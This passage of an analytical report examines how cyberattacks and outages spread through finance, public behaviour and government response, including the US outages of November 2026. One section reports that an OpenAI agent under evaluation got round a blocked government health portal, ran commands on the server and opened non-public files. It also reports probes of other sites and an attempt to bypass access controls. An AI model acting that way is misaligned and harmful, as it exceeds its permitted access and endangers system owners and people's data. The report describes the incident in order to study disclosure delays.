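| Cash at banks and funds | Hours to days | Late payments, use of central-bank loans |
| Lending to businesses | Months | Loans refused or not renewed |

Danielsson expects AI to shorten the early part of a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. AI can do less to speed up the effect on borrowers. If a bank's two-year loans fall due evenly and it stops renewing them, about 4 per cent of the lending ends each month, or a quarter in six months. A business that has just renewed its loan may not be affected for two years.

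Late payments cause harm sooner. In *Cash is King* (2016), the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median small American business held enough cash to cover 27 days of spending with no money coming in. Most could get through a payment failure that lasted a day, but about half would run out of cash if customers couldn't pay them for a month. If the failure also locked businesses out of their accounts, they couldn't pay wages due during that time, however much money they had in the bank.

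### Whether a share-price fall forecasts real damage

Share prices are convenient evidence of a cyberattack's effects because they are available long before anyone has counted the losses. In *Who Pays?*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Surnow argues that small cyberattacks cause brief dips and major ones can cause large, prolonged falls. This is plausible, but what the fall measured differs a great deal from case to case.

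Equifax, a US credit-reference company, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had stolen the personal data of well over 100 million people. No power, water or payment service had failed, but Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week and took roughly two years to recover. At the low point, the company was worth about $6 billion less than before. Surnow's figures for its short-term costs, legal settlements and compulsory security improvements total $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion. Investors may have feared higher costs or a loss of business.

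CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 stopped services in many countries. The company's shares fell about 11 per cent on the day of the update and kept falling for some weeks, but were back near their old level by the end of the year. The share price reflected what investors thought CrowdStrike would owe its customers and how many it would lose, so it was a poor guide to how many operations hospitals had postponed.

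Researchers use event studies to separate an incident's effect from the day's other news. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given the whole market's movement, and subtract this from what it actually did:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues studied how share prices responded to successful attacks on US companies in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018). Prices fell significantly when attackers had taken consumers' financial information, and hardly reacted otherwise. Credit ratings also worsened at the firms that lost such information, and sales growth slowed at the large firms and retailers among them. A fall in the share price is therefore some indication of a company's later troubles. Such studies are less useful for infrastructure, where the main harm is usually a stopped service rather than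 stolen data.

The method also fails when an attack is large enough to move the whole market. Suppose a national blackout sends the market down by 5 per cent, and a utility's shares normally move half as much as the market, so they would be expected to fall by 2.5 per cent. If they fall by 4 per cent, the method attributes only 1.5 percentage points to the blackout and subtracts the other 2.5 as ordinary market movement, although the blackout caused that too.

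Many infrastructure operators have no share price. Colonial Pipeline, for example, is privately owned, and the water authority attacked in Aliquippa is a public body. When an operator is publicly traded, a fall in its share price is best treated as a forecast of what the event will cost shareholders. To estimate harm to users, a forecaster would do better to start from the number of customers cut off and the expected length of the outage.

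### When halts, loans and reconciliation fail

Trading halts give people time to check the news and find buyers. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A halt works best when a faulty program or a false report caused the fall, as the five-second pause of 2010 suggests, but it can't remove a sound reason to sell. Money and Banking's *Cyber Instability* recounts that the attacks of September 2001 closed the New York Stock Exchange. When it reopened on 17 September, the Dow Jones index fell by about 7 per cent. A halt in one market can also push the selling into another, since a firm that urgently needs cash will sell whatever it still can.

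Central-bank loans replace missing cash, as they did in 1985 and 2001, but they depend on working payment systems. Danielsson warns that an attack on those systems could stop the loans from reaching the banks that need them. Loans also don't repair records, so if an attacker has scrambled a bank's accounts, the central bank can refill the bank's reserves, but the bank still doesn't know which customer owns what. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might then have to declare a bank holiday, closing banks while they restore their systems.

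Reconciliation is the routine check of a bank's records against those of the banks and customers it deals with, often at the end of the day. It finds missing or altered payments as long as one side still has a correct copy. Sheltered Harbor, an American industry scheme, keeps protected copies of account data for this purpose, and in 2019 it covered about 70 per cent of deposit accounts. These copies help less if the attacker began changing records long before anyone noticed, because the copies will contain the changes too. Fedwire payments are also final, so a bank that finds in the evening that it sent money to the wrong place that morning has to ask the recipient to return it.

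All three dampers are weakest when markets are already in trouble. Danielsson argues that most cyberattacks stay contained, and that the danger comes from an attack during a crisis, when officials are busy and investors take a late payment as a sign that the bank is failing. Attackers can choose such a moment because signs of stress, such as banks' borrowing rates, are easy to observe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that markets are under severe stress on 2 per cent of days, and that a major attack on a payment system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a financial crisis on a calm day and a 20 per cent chance on a stressed one. An attack on a random day would then cause a crisis about once in 200 times, and four-fifths of those crises would occur on stressed days. An attacker who waited for a stressed day would cause a crisis one time in five. A forecaster could learn almost nothing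 about this risk from a record of attacks that banks had absorbed on calm days, however long the record was.

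## How the public responds

Governments have often feared that frightened people would lose control of themselves after a large attack. One of the best-documented forecasts of this kind comes from Britain shortly before the Second World War. According to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a group of leading psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health in 1938 to expect three psychiatric casualties from bombing for every physical one. That implied three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other acute conditions within six months.

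Heavy bombing of London began in September 1940, but the expected psychiatric patients didn't come. Titmuss found no rise in insanity. Suicides fell, and recorded drunkenness dropped by more than half. These statistics are weaker evidence than they seem, because the armed forces had taken many young men out of the civilian population. But the forecast was still far too high. Planners had overestimated deaths and injuries, and they were also wrong to expect three psychiatric cases for every person killed or injured. Bombing killed or injured about 300,000 people in Britain during the whole war, which would have meant 900,000 psychiatric cases at that ratio. Hospitals and clinics treated far fewer.

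Some later historians suspected that doctors had missed cases or recorded them as physical illness. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004) checked hospital admissions and medical reports and found some under-reporting but no hidden epidemic. They concluded that planners had underestimated how well people adapt and how much it helped that so many civilians had useful war work.

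In the spring of 1941, fear of bombing led tens of thousands of people to leave Plymouth each evening and sleep in the surrounding countryside. Many came back to work in the morning. This was a reasonable precaution against night raids, though some officials took it as a sign of collapsing morale. A forecast that people would leave would have been right, and it would have let officials prepare transport and shelter.

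### What counts as panic

Sociologists who study disasters use "panic" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean anything from a stampede to a long queue for petrol. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), Enrico Quarantelli defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore both their ties to others and the consequences of what they do. A parent who runs back into a burning house for a child is terrified but is not panicking in this sense.

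Quarantelli found that people panic only if they believe that they may be trapped, that they can do nothing about the threat and that nobody will help them. They must also think that escape is still possible, which is why miners who know that a tunnel has collapsed behind them don't stampede. These conditions rarely arise for people at home during a power cut, but they are more likely in a crowded underground station or a stadium that suddenly goes dark. The number of such places affected is therefore a better guide to the risk of panic than the total number of people without electricity.

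In 1963, Quarantelli and Russell Dynes helped found Ohio State University's Disaster Research Center, which sent researchers to disasters soon after they happened. In *When Disaster Strikes* (1972), the two reported that officials usually have more trouble persuading people to leave than stopping them from fleeing. Survivors and neighbours begin rescuing others before professional help arrives.

They also found that looting after disasters was rare. *What Looting in Civil Disturbances Really Means* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1968) contrasts it with looting in riots. After a disaster, the few looters tend to be outsiders who act alone and in secret, and local people condemn them. In a riot, many local people loot openly, with the support of others.

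New York's blackouts show that people may respond to a power cut calmly or with looting. The city stayed largely calm in November 1965 and again in August 2003. But in July 1977, people looted or damaged about 1,600 shops and lit more than 1,000 fires, and police made over 3,000 arrests. The 1977 blackout began at about half past nine on a hot evening, after most shopkeepers had gone home, in a city with high unemployment. The 1965 blackout began at about half past five, when many shops were still open and their owners could guard them. Anyone forecasting looting only from the number of people without power would have missed these differences.

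In his essay *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson uses disaster research to criticise "cyber-doom" scenarios, in which a cyberattack brings down critical infrastructure and then the economy or society itself. He argues that these scenarios are unrealistic and continue an older Western fear of technology out of control. Some people use them deliberately because they believe fear persuades better than a sober discussion of strategy. In his view, the scenarios also encourage centralised and militarised policies, when it would be better to build on people's ability to organise themselves.

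Lawson's argument is a strong objection to any scenario that goes straight from a blackout to riots, but it is less useful for judging how much damage the blackout itself would do. People can behave admirably and still die because a dialysis centre has no power. A forecaster who accepts Lawson's view of behaviour should therefore lower the estimate of harm from disorder, but has no reason to change the estimate of harm from lost services.

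### When the threat is invisible, widespread or long

Much of the research behind these findings concerns tornadoes, floods and earthquakes. In these disasters, survivors can see what has happened, help can come from undamaged places nearby, and the immediate danger soon ends. A cyberattack on infrastructure, by contrast, might have no visible cause, affect a whole country at once and start again after each repair.

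An invisible threat can lead far more people to evacuate than officials advise. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. That covered roughly 3,400 people, but about 144,000 left from within 15 miles. A traffic forecast based on the official advice would therefore have been too low by a factor of about 40. Nobody could see the radiation, and officials had contradicted one another for two days. Most people left in an orderly way and came home within days, so this was not panic in Quarantelli's sense.

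People seem to help one another even when they know that somebody caused the harm deliberately. Drury, Cocking and Reicher studied survivors of the July 2005 London bombings in *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009). Strangers in dark, smoky train carriages had shared water, tended wounds and reassured one another, without knowing whether there were more bombs. Many described a sense of unity with the other passengers. It's unclear whether people scattered across a country, alone and without working phones, would feel the same.

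Puerto Rico's experience after Hurricane Maria gives some idea of how people respond to a long blackout. The storm destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and some customers waited almost a year for power. Residents set up communal kitchens and cleared roads themselves. Many also left, and the population fell by nearly 4 per cent in the year to July 2018. The blackout explains only part of this decline, because the storm also wrecked homes and workplaces. Those who left could also move somewhere with electricity, whereas in a national blackout the nearest such place might be in another country.

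No recorded case combines an unseen cause with a nationwide power cut lasting several weeks. The Iberian blackout of 2025 covered most of two countries with little disorder, but most people had power again within a day. Forecasters should therefore give wide ranges for public behaviour in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. They should still not return to the 1938 assumption of mass hysteria, since even the least typical of these cases led to movement and mutual help instead.

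### How sensible purchases empty a stock

People buy more when they expect a shortage, and they can cause one even if each of them buys only a little extra. British supermarkets ran out of pasta and toilet paper in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The market research company Kantar found that only about 3 per cent of people who bought dry pasta took home extraordinary quantities. Much of the surge came from ordinary shoppers who added a few items and went to the shops more often.

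Fuel is the clearest infrastructure example. Colonial Pipeline, which normally carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its line on 7 May 2021 after the ransomware attack on its business systems. According to the price-tracking company GasBuddy, American drivers bought about 20 per cent more petrol on the following Monday than on the Monday before, and about 40 per cent more in five south-eastern states. At the worst point, around 70 per cent of filling stations in North Carolina and nearly 90 per cent in Washington, D.C., had no fuel.

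The company restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, but the number of stations without fuel peaked afterwards, at more than 16,000. Over 10,000 still had none on 18 May. Deliveries took days to recover because fuel moves through the pipe at little more than walking pace. The pipeline wasn't the only cause of the shortage, since some stations also ran out in Florida, where most fuel arrives by ship.

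A simple example shows how drivers can cause a shortage by themselves. Suppose a town has 10,000 cars, each of which uses 5 litres a day. Drivers normally refill a 50-litre tank when it is down to 10 litres, so on an average day the tanks hold 30 litres each and the town buys 50,000 litres. Its filling stations have 100,000 litres in stock and receive another 50,000 a day. Then bad news persuades a share x of drivers to fill up on the same day, whatever is in their tanks. They need 20 litres each on average, and everyone else buys as usual:

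litres wanted = 200,000x + 50,000(1 − x)

If more than two-thirds of drivers top up on the same day, the stations run dry that day even though every delivery has arrived. If deliveries have stopped, a third of drivers is enough. The fuel has moved from the stations to cars that didn't need it yet, so drivers who arrive late with 10 litres left can't get any. This happens without anyone wasting fuel or buying more than one tankful.

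Each driver's decision to fill up early is reasonable. If an early trip to the filling station takes $5 worth of time, and a few days without a car would cost $200, the trip is worth making once the chance of a shortage is above 2.5 per cent. These early purchases then raise that chance for everyone else. The surge in buying ends by itself, because a driver who has just filled up needs no fuel for eight days. Sales should then fall below normal, unless a new reason to buy appears.

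Officials can start a rush to stock up even when there has been no attack. In March 2012, British tanker drivers were threatening to strike, and a government minister suggested that people keep some petrol in a jerrycan at home. By the next day, petrol sales at independent filling stations were up by 172 per cent. The strike never took place, and the main harm came from the precautions. One woman in York was badly burned while pouring petrol between containers in her kitchen.

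### Stress and confidence after a simulated attack

How people behave in a shortage is a poor guide to how they feel after an attack, which psychologists have tested separately. In *Cyberterrorism*, Gross, Canetti and Vashdi (2017) reported experiments in which Israeli adults watched simulated news reports of a conventional terrorist attack, a cyberattack that killed people, or a cyberattack that only cost money or exposed data. A control group saw no attack.

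The cyberattacks made people more anxious, and the deadly ones affected them about as much as conventional terrorism. Viewers also felt less secure and reassessed their trust in public institutions. Many favoured forceful government action, which could affect how governments respond. In related laboratory work, Canetti and other colleagues staged a hack of participants' own computers and measured their cortisol, a stress hormone. It rose in those who believed they had been hacked.

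These experiments show that a cyberattack can distress people even when they see no explosion and know none of the victims. But the experiments measured feelings and opinions shortly after a single exposure, and didn't follow what people did over the next weeks. Israelis also have long experience of terrorism, which could make them either more sensitive to an attack or more used to it. And the news reports told viewers there had been an attack, while people in a real outage may spend days wondering whether there has been one.

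### The American outages of November 2026

A series of well-known services failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, giving Americans reason to wonder about the cause. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) and FOX 2 Detroit's *Outages everywhere* describe most of the failures and the causes operators gave.

| Date | Operator | What users lost | Stated cause |
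|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other work tools, for about a day | Software bug, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nearly all departing flights, for almost five hours | Router installation that flooded the network with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Prompt payments and transfers | Software bug in hardware systems |
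| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights, for an hour and a half | Technology fault, not explained |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and parts of iCloud | Internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Staff access to a classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* counts 13 services with reported faults from 11 November, but only nine operators confirmed one. The other four rested on complaints to Downdetector, a website where users report problems. Bank of America and U.S. Bank, for example, said their systems were running normally. UA.News' *美国大范围系统故障与11月17日的“网络末日”* (2026), a longer Chinese version of its article, explains how one fault can look like several. Customers of different banks send one another money through Zelle, so a delay at JPMorgan Chase can hold up a payment from a bank that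 is working normally, and the sender may then report the wrong bank.

Some disruptions took a long time to explain. Khaleej Times' *US air travel disruptions continue into third day; over 5,200 flights affected* (2026) reports that on 15 November the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said there was no evidence of a cyberattack on the flight system, but that nobody knew the root cause. A fuller account came on 1 December. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) describes testimony to Congress by the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford. He said a technician from the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was defective. The work sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line and affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres.

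L3Harris gave a different explanation, that two types of router were incompatible. The dispute is some evidence against an attack, since a contractor facing blame for more than 18,000 cancelled flights would have had a strong reason to mention hackers if it could. The denials in the first days were weaker evidence, because officials who have found no sign of an intruder after a few hours can honestly say so even if one is there.

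The cause of the banking trouble is less clear. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a bug, but the Cato Institute and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner blamed patches for the outages at the banks and the NSA, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 software flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. With so many repairs under way, several organisations could have outages in the same week without any coordination. One security specialist told Forlini that he expects the number of patches to peak and then fall. Until it does, the public may see more clusters of outages.

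### A rumour that came before the outages

Many people connected the failures because they had already heard that something would happen on 17 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) describes one viral message, which said that hackers would break into everything connected to the internet, bank balances would show zero, and the internet would stay off for three months while an AI system repaired it.

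According to IBTimes UK, the rumour began in late October, about two weeks before Microsoft's outage. It combined several real announcements. The Pentagon had published a plan in September for military bases to operate for at least 90 days if civilian systems failed, and people on social media turned this into a 90-day national blackout. The rumoured date matched a routine test of the emergency alert system, announced the same month. Britain and the EU were also asking households to prepare for emergencies.

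Some people stood to gain from the rumour. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that someone had altered a video to make President Trump appear to announce the blackout, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The account that posted the video urged viewers to buy cryptocurrency before the blackout.

The outages that came next were poor evidence for the rumour, although they seemed to confirm it. Failures of large computer systems are common, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe for a certain date is likely to find some shortly before it. A Spanish-language TikTok post claimed that the blackout had already begun, citing Microsoft and the grounded flights. On 17 November the alert test took about a minute and the power stayed on. Some users then moved the predicted blackout to 3 December, which was only the backup date for the test.

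Officials repeatedly denied that the outages were a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said they were not, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 per cent certain that hackers were not involved. Banking regulators telephoned lenders within minutes of JPMorgan's failure, and one person told Vicens and Anand that banks were asked to tell customers not to panic. Watford reports in *Outages, alerts new fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* that Vice President JD Vance told Americans they didn't need to rush to stockpile food, but added that "you have to be prepared for everything", so listeners could take his remarks as advice for or against stockpiling.

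It is hard to tell whether the denials worked. Thomas Holton, a cybercrime researcher at Michigan State University, told FOX 2 Detroit that people who hear that an outage was not an attack still want to know why it happened and how long the repair will take. Prominent figures also added to the worry. The former White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said she had been checking her bank account "with a little bit of worry", and the activist Laura Loomer urged Americans to keep cash, according to Skinner.

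People sometimes watch and share videos to mock them, so view counts don't measure belief. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned in Watford's article against treating viral posts as evidence that public beliefs had changed. He said most such theories fade as the news moves on. A false rumour can still do harm before it fades. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, federal emergency workers in part of North Carolina paused some door-to-door work because of reported threats, while false stories about their agency were circulating widely.

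### What people actually bought

Sales rose, and they are better evidence of changed behaviour than online talk. Walmart reported more purchases of propane, bottled water and camping gear, according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions* reports that 21 of the 26 more expensive generator models on Costco's website had sold out by 15 November. The sell-outs show that demand exceeded stock, but not how many generators people bought.

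It is difficult to blame the outages for the faster growth in Costco's sales, because all of it came before the first outage. The company's finance chief noticed stronger sales of rice, tinned food and water in late October. Comparable US sales, excluding petrol, were 8.1 per cent higher in October than a year earlier, and the investment firm Mizuho estimated growth of 11 to 12 per cent in the month's last week. If the month had four equal weeks, growth in the first three was about 7 per cent, so it rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in the last. Holiday shopping may explain some of that increase.

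*Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reports that sales at Survival Frog, which sells emergency food and equipment, rose by 450 per cent between 27 October and 16 November, but 16 of those 21 days had passed before Microsoft's service failed. The company supplied the figure itself, and it is weak evidence about the country as a whole because a small number of new customers can multiply a specialist shop's sales. Mint's *Doomsday fears, blackout rumours and tech outages* adds that Google searches for "emergency supplies" were up 300 per cent on a year earlier, but many people who search don't buy.

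Analysts disagreed about how to describe the buying. Mizuho called it panic buying. Nik Modi of RBC Capital Markets saw a "modest tailwind" for a few kinds of product, and warned that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could turn deliberate stocking up into panic buying within days. Modi's description fits the sales figures better. None of the reports describes flight or disorder, and most people seem to have been buying things they could use later anyway.

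The link between a message and a change in behaviour is clearer in Britain. On 22 October the government began a campaign called Be Ready, which asked households to keep three days' supplies and some cash in case card payments failed. Ma (2026), in *British households are hoarding emergency supplies*, reports that people held up to £700 million in extra cash over the following five weeks. Withdrawals ran at about twice the pace of the three previous years. The Bank of England didn't give a reason, but the increase fits the campaign's timing and its advice to keep cash.

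The total withdrawn averages about £25 for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households. That could mean one household in four taking out £100, or far fewer taking out much more. The difference matters because widely spread cash would help more people buy food during a payment failure.

Food sales rose too, by 0.8 per cent from September to October. Supermarkets told the Office for National Statistics that the campaign had increased sales of tinned food and long-life milk. Sales at clothing and shoe shops rose even more, by 1.5 per cent, so emergency supplies can't explain the whole increase in retail sales. The October figures also cover only the first days of the campaign, which began late in the month.

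Advice to store extra food can protect people from a shortage or cause one, depending on how quickly they follow it. If every household bought three extra days of food in a single week, demand that week would rise by 43 per cent, and many shops would run out. Spread over a year, the same purchases would raise demand by less than 1 per cent. Households would then have a reserve before an attack, and fewer would need to rush to the shops after it.

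## How governments and operators respond

Officials and operators decide whether a service runs and when its users hear what went wrong. These decisions can lengthen or shorten a disruption, and sometimes they cause one. On 29 October 2022, every train run by DSB, Denmark's largest railway company, stopped for several hours after Supeo, a small software supplier, shut down its servers as a precaution. Attackers had broken into Supeo but hadn't touched the trains. The drivers had to stop because they needed an app on those servers for information such as speed limits.

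### Stopping a service that still works

A precautionary shutdown is an operator's decision to stop a working service for fear that it is or may become compromised. Supeo made that choice, as Colonial Pipeline had done the year before. The operator usually has to decide before it knows how far the intruders have got. Let p be the probability that they will do damage if the service keeps running, L the loss if they do, and C the cost of stopping. If a shutdown would prevent the damage, it is the cheaper choice on average when

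C < p × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a pipeline for two days to check its controls costs $4 million, and that an attack on the controls would cost $100 million. The operator should stop if the probability of an attack is above 4 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the expected cost of continuing to run is $10 million, so stopping saves $6 million on average. But nine times out of ten there would have been no attack, and the shutdown will look like a mistake afterwards.

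The operator could also keep running while specialists spend a day checking, and stop only if they find intruders. Suppose intruders who mean to do damage have a 20 per cent chance of doing it that day. The expected cost is then 0.1 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 4), or about $2.3 million, which is less than the cost of stopping at once. If the chance of damage that day is 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to $5.2 million and the operator should stop immediately. So if AI shortens the time between a break-in and an attempt to do damage, forecasters should expect more precautionary shutdowns, even if break-ins don't become more common.

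An operator's own costs may lead it to a decision that isn't best for the public. If stopping costs customers $3 million and the operator only $1 million, but the operator would bear all the damage from an attack, it will stop when p reaches 1 per cent. In Denmark, DSB and its passengers bore much of the cost of Supeo's caution. An operator that earns money only while the service runs, and isn't liable for harm to the public, may instead keep running for too long.

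### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, software that makes a victim's files unreadable until the victim pays. The ministry's tax and customs systems went offline. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million, and the government refused to pay.

The country still had electricity and water, but the state could no longer do some of its routine work. Customs officers went back to paper forms and email, and goods piled up at ports and in warehouses. The ministry postponed tax deadlines. It paid public employees from old copies of the payroll, so some teachers were underpaid or not paid at all.

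President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office and about three weeks after the attack began. The declaration let agencies buy equipment and hire help without the usual delays. He later said the attackers had hit 27 institutions, nine of them severely. The tax and customs systems came back in June, roughly two months after they failed. No similar country went through the same attack without emergency powers, so it is impossible to tell how much longer the recovery would have taken without them.

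On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs Costa Rica's public hospitals. The fund switched off its digital patient records to protect them, so doctors wrote on paper. Thousands of patients missed appointments in the first days. Here too the operator's precaution caused part of the loss of service, though leaving the records online might have done far more harm.

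Nobody has reported a role for AI in these attacks, but they are a useful guide to what a forecast should measure. Measuring days of customs delay, unpaid wages and missed appointments would have captured much more of the damage than counting households without power or water, since that count would have been zero.

### How long it took Australia to learn of a breach

Conti announced its own attack on Costa Rica because it wanted a ransom. Australia's government received no such announcement for almost three months after an AI agent broke into one of its websites. OpenAI was running the agent in internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria.

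The agent tried to get information from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked access to some of it, the agent found a way to run commands on the server and opened non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages released in November and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

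| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
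| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises | 101 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which is when it happened in US time. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* dates it to 18 July, a month too late, which makes OpenAI's email look much prompter than it was.

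More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it only because its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of older activity. Services Australia had not noticed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

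OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before telling the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The company emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff there didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Ministers and officials used the remaining 13 days to check the flaw, brief one another and prepare an announcement.

Such delays can shrink quickly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The 83 days before OpenAI's first email are therefore already out of date as an estimate of the company's normal delay. The improvement is little evidence of how quickly victims will be told about hacks by agents whose owners don't monitor them or would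 rather keep quiet.

The first accounts of the breach were also partly wrong, so a forecast judged against them could be scored wrongly. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, and a ministerial briefing repeated this eight days later. But in its apology OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said on 24 September that the agent had used three other government websites much as a member of the public might. OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key at one of them and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at another.

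The only loss of service came when the government itself took the portal offline, 88 days after the breach. This was a sensible precaution because the flaw was still there, and closing a site that researchers used for aggregate statistics did so little harm that even a small chance of another intrusion justified it. The same reasoning would not apply to the system that pays patients' medical bills, because closing it would do much more harm.

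### Attribution and the demand for retaliation

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. The United States took 25 days to publicly blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures. Western governments took 75 days to blame Russia for disabling part of the Viasat satellite network at the start of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain and the United States took more than seven months to attribute NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017. Governments may privately have known sooner in all three cases. But a list like this leaves out attacks that no government attributes, so it makes attribution look quicker and more certain than it is.

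AI agents make attribution harder because a government must also establish whether anyone intended the attack. Investigators may be able to tell from a server's records which commands arrived, but not whether a spy or a model on a research task sent them. Services Australia learned from OpenAI which it was. During a crisis between two states, officials might have to act before any developer comes forward, and might retaliate against a government that had no part in the attack.

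Public demand for retaliation seems to depend heavily on whether an attack kills people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure, only some of which were deadly. Among the cyberattacks, only the deadly ones led to strong support for retaliation. Anger explained the link between the attacks and this support better than anxiety or a sense of threat did.

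Americans may be more restrained in responding to cyberattacks than to bombs, even when the damage is the same, according to Kreps and Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), another set of survey experiments. Both studies suggest that a power cut that killed nobody would probably bring little public pressure for military action.

Shandler and colleagues measured anger after a clear news report. In a real blackout, people may not know for months how many died or whether there was an attack, and their anger might be weaker if the facts emerged slowly. Leaders can also retaliate without public pressure, or resist pressure to retaliate. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what voters would tolerate than about what a government would do.

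### Who can give orders when several sectors fail

A government that is slow to identify an attacker can still restore services, provided that somebody can set priorities. The United States may have nobody who can do this in a large cyberattack, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. CISA is the national coordinator but has no clear authority to direct other agencies. In an emergency, the agencies would meet in an informal forum called the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and in most cases don't have to cooperate.

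Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5* quotes Newsweek's account of a draft update to the federal response plan, which divides the work in a similar way. The FBI would investigate, CISA would help the affected organisations and intelligence officials would analyse the threat. This arrangement is workable while each agency can do its job separately, but it is harder to run when hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges all need fuel from the same few tankers, because someone has to decide who gets it first.

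CSIS expects an attack across several sectors to disrupt digital communications too, so it proposes a physical operations centre where the agencies, the military and state and local officials would sit together. Connecting every pair of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors directly would take 120 channels, compared with 16 through a single hub. But a centre in Washington would mainly help officials talk to one another, and they would still need a way to reach a waterworks whose telephones had failed.

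The gap in authority may be narrower than CSIS suggests. A 2015 law lets the energy secretary order power companies to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time once the president declares a grid security emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency can assign tasks to other federal agencies after a declared disaster. CSIS says the handling of recent smaller cyberattacks needs improvement, but it names no case in which unclear authority made an outage longer. The weakness is plausible, but forecasters have no data yet on how many hours or days it would add to an outage.

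### Do officials fear the public too much?

Some disaster researchers think officials make emergencies worse because they expect the public to behave badly. *Elites and Panic* (2008), by the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, uses the term "elite panic" and argues that people in power may fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Officials who expect disorder may withhold information that people need to protect themselves, or send police to guard property rather than rescue people.

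Two days after Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in August 2005, the mayor ordered most of the city's police to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looting. Many reports of murder and gang violence later proved false or exaggerated. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski argued in *Metaphors Matter* (2006) that such reports led officials to treat survivors as a threat.

One objection is that few officials panic by the strict definition sociologists use when they deny that the public panics. A mayor who moves police officers because of a false report has made a bad decision, but he hasn't lost his self-control or fled. A more serious objection is that officials have other reasons to keep quiet, such as doubts about the facts or a wish not to alert an attacker.

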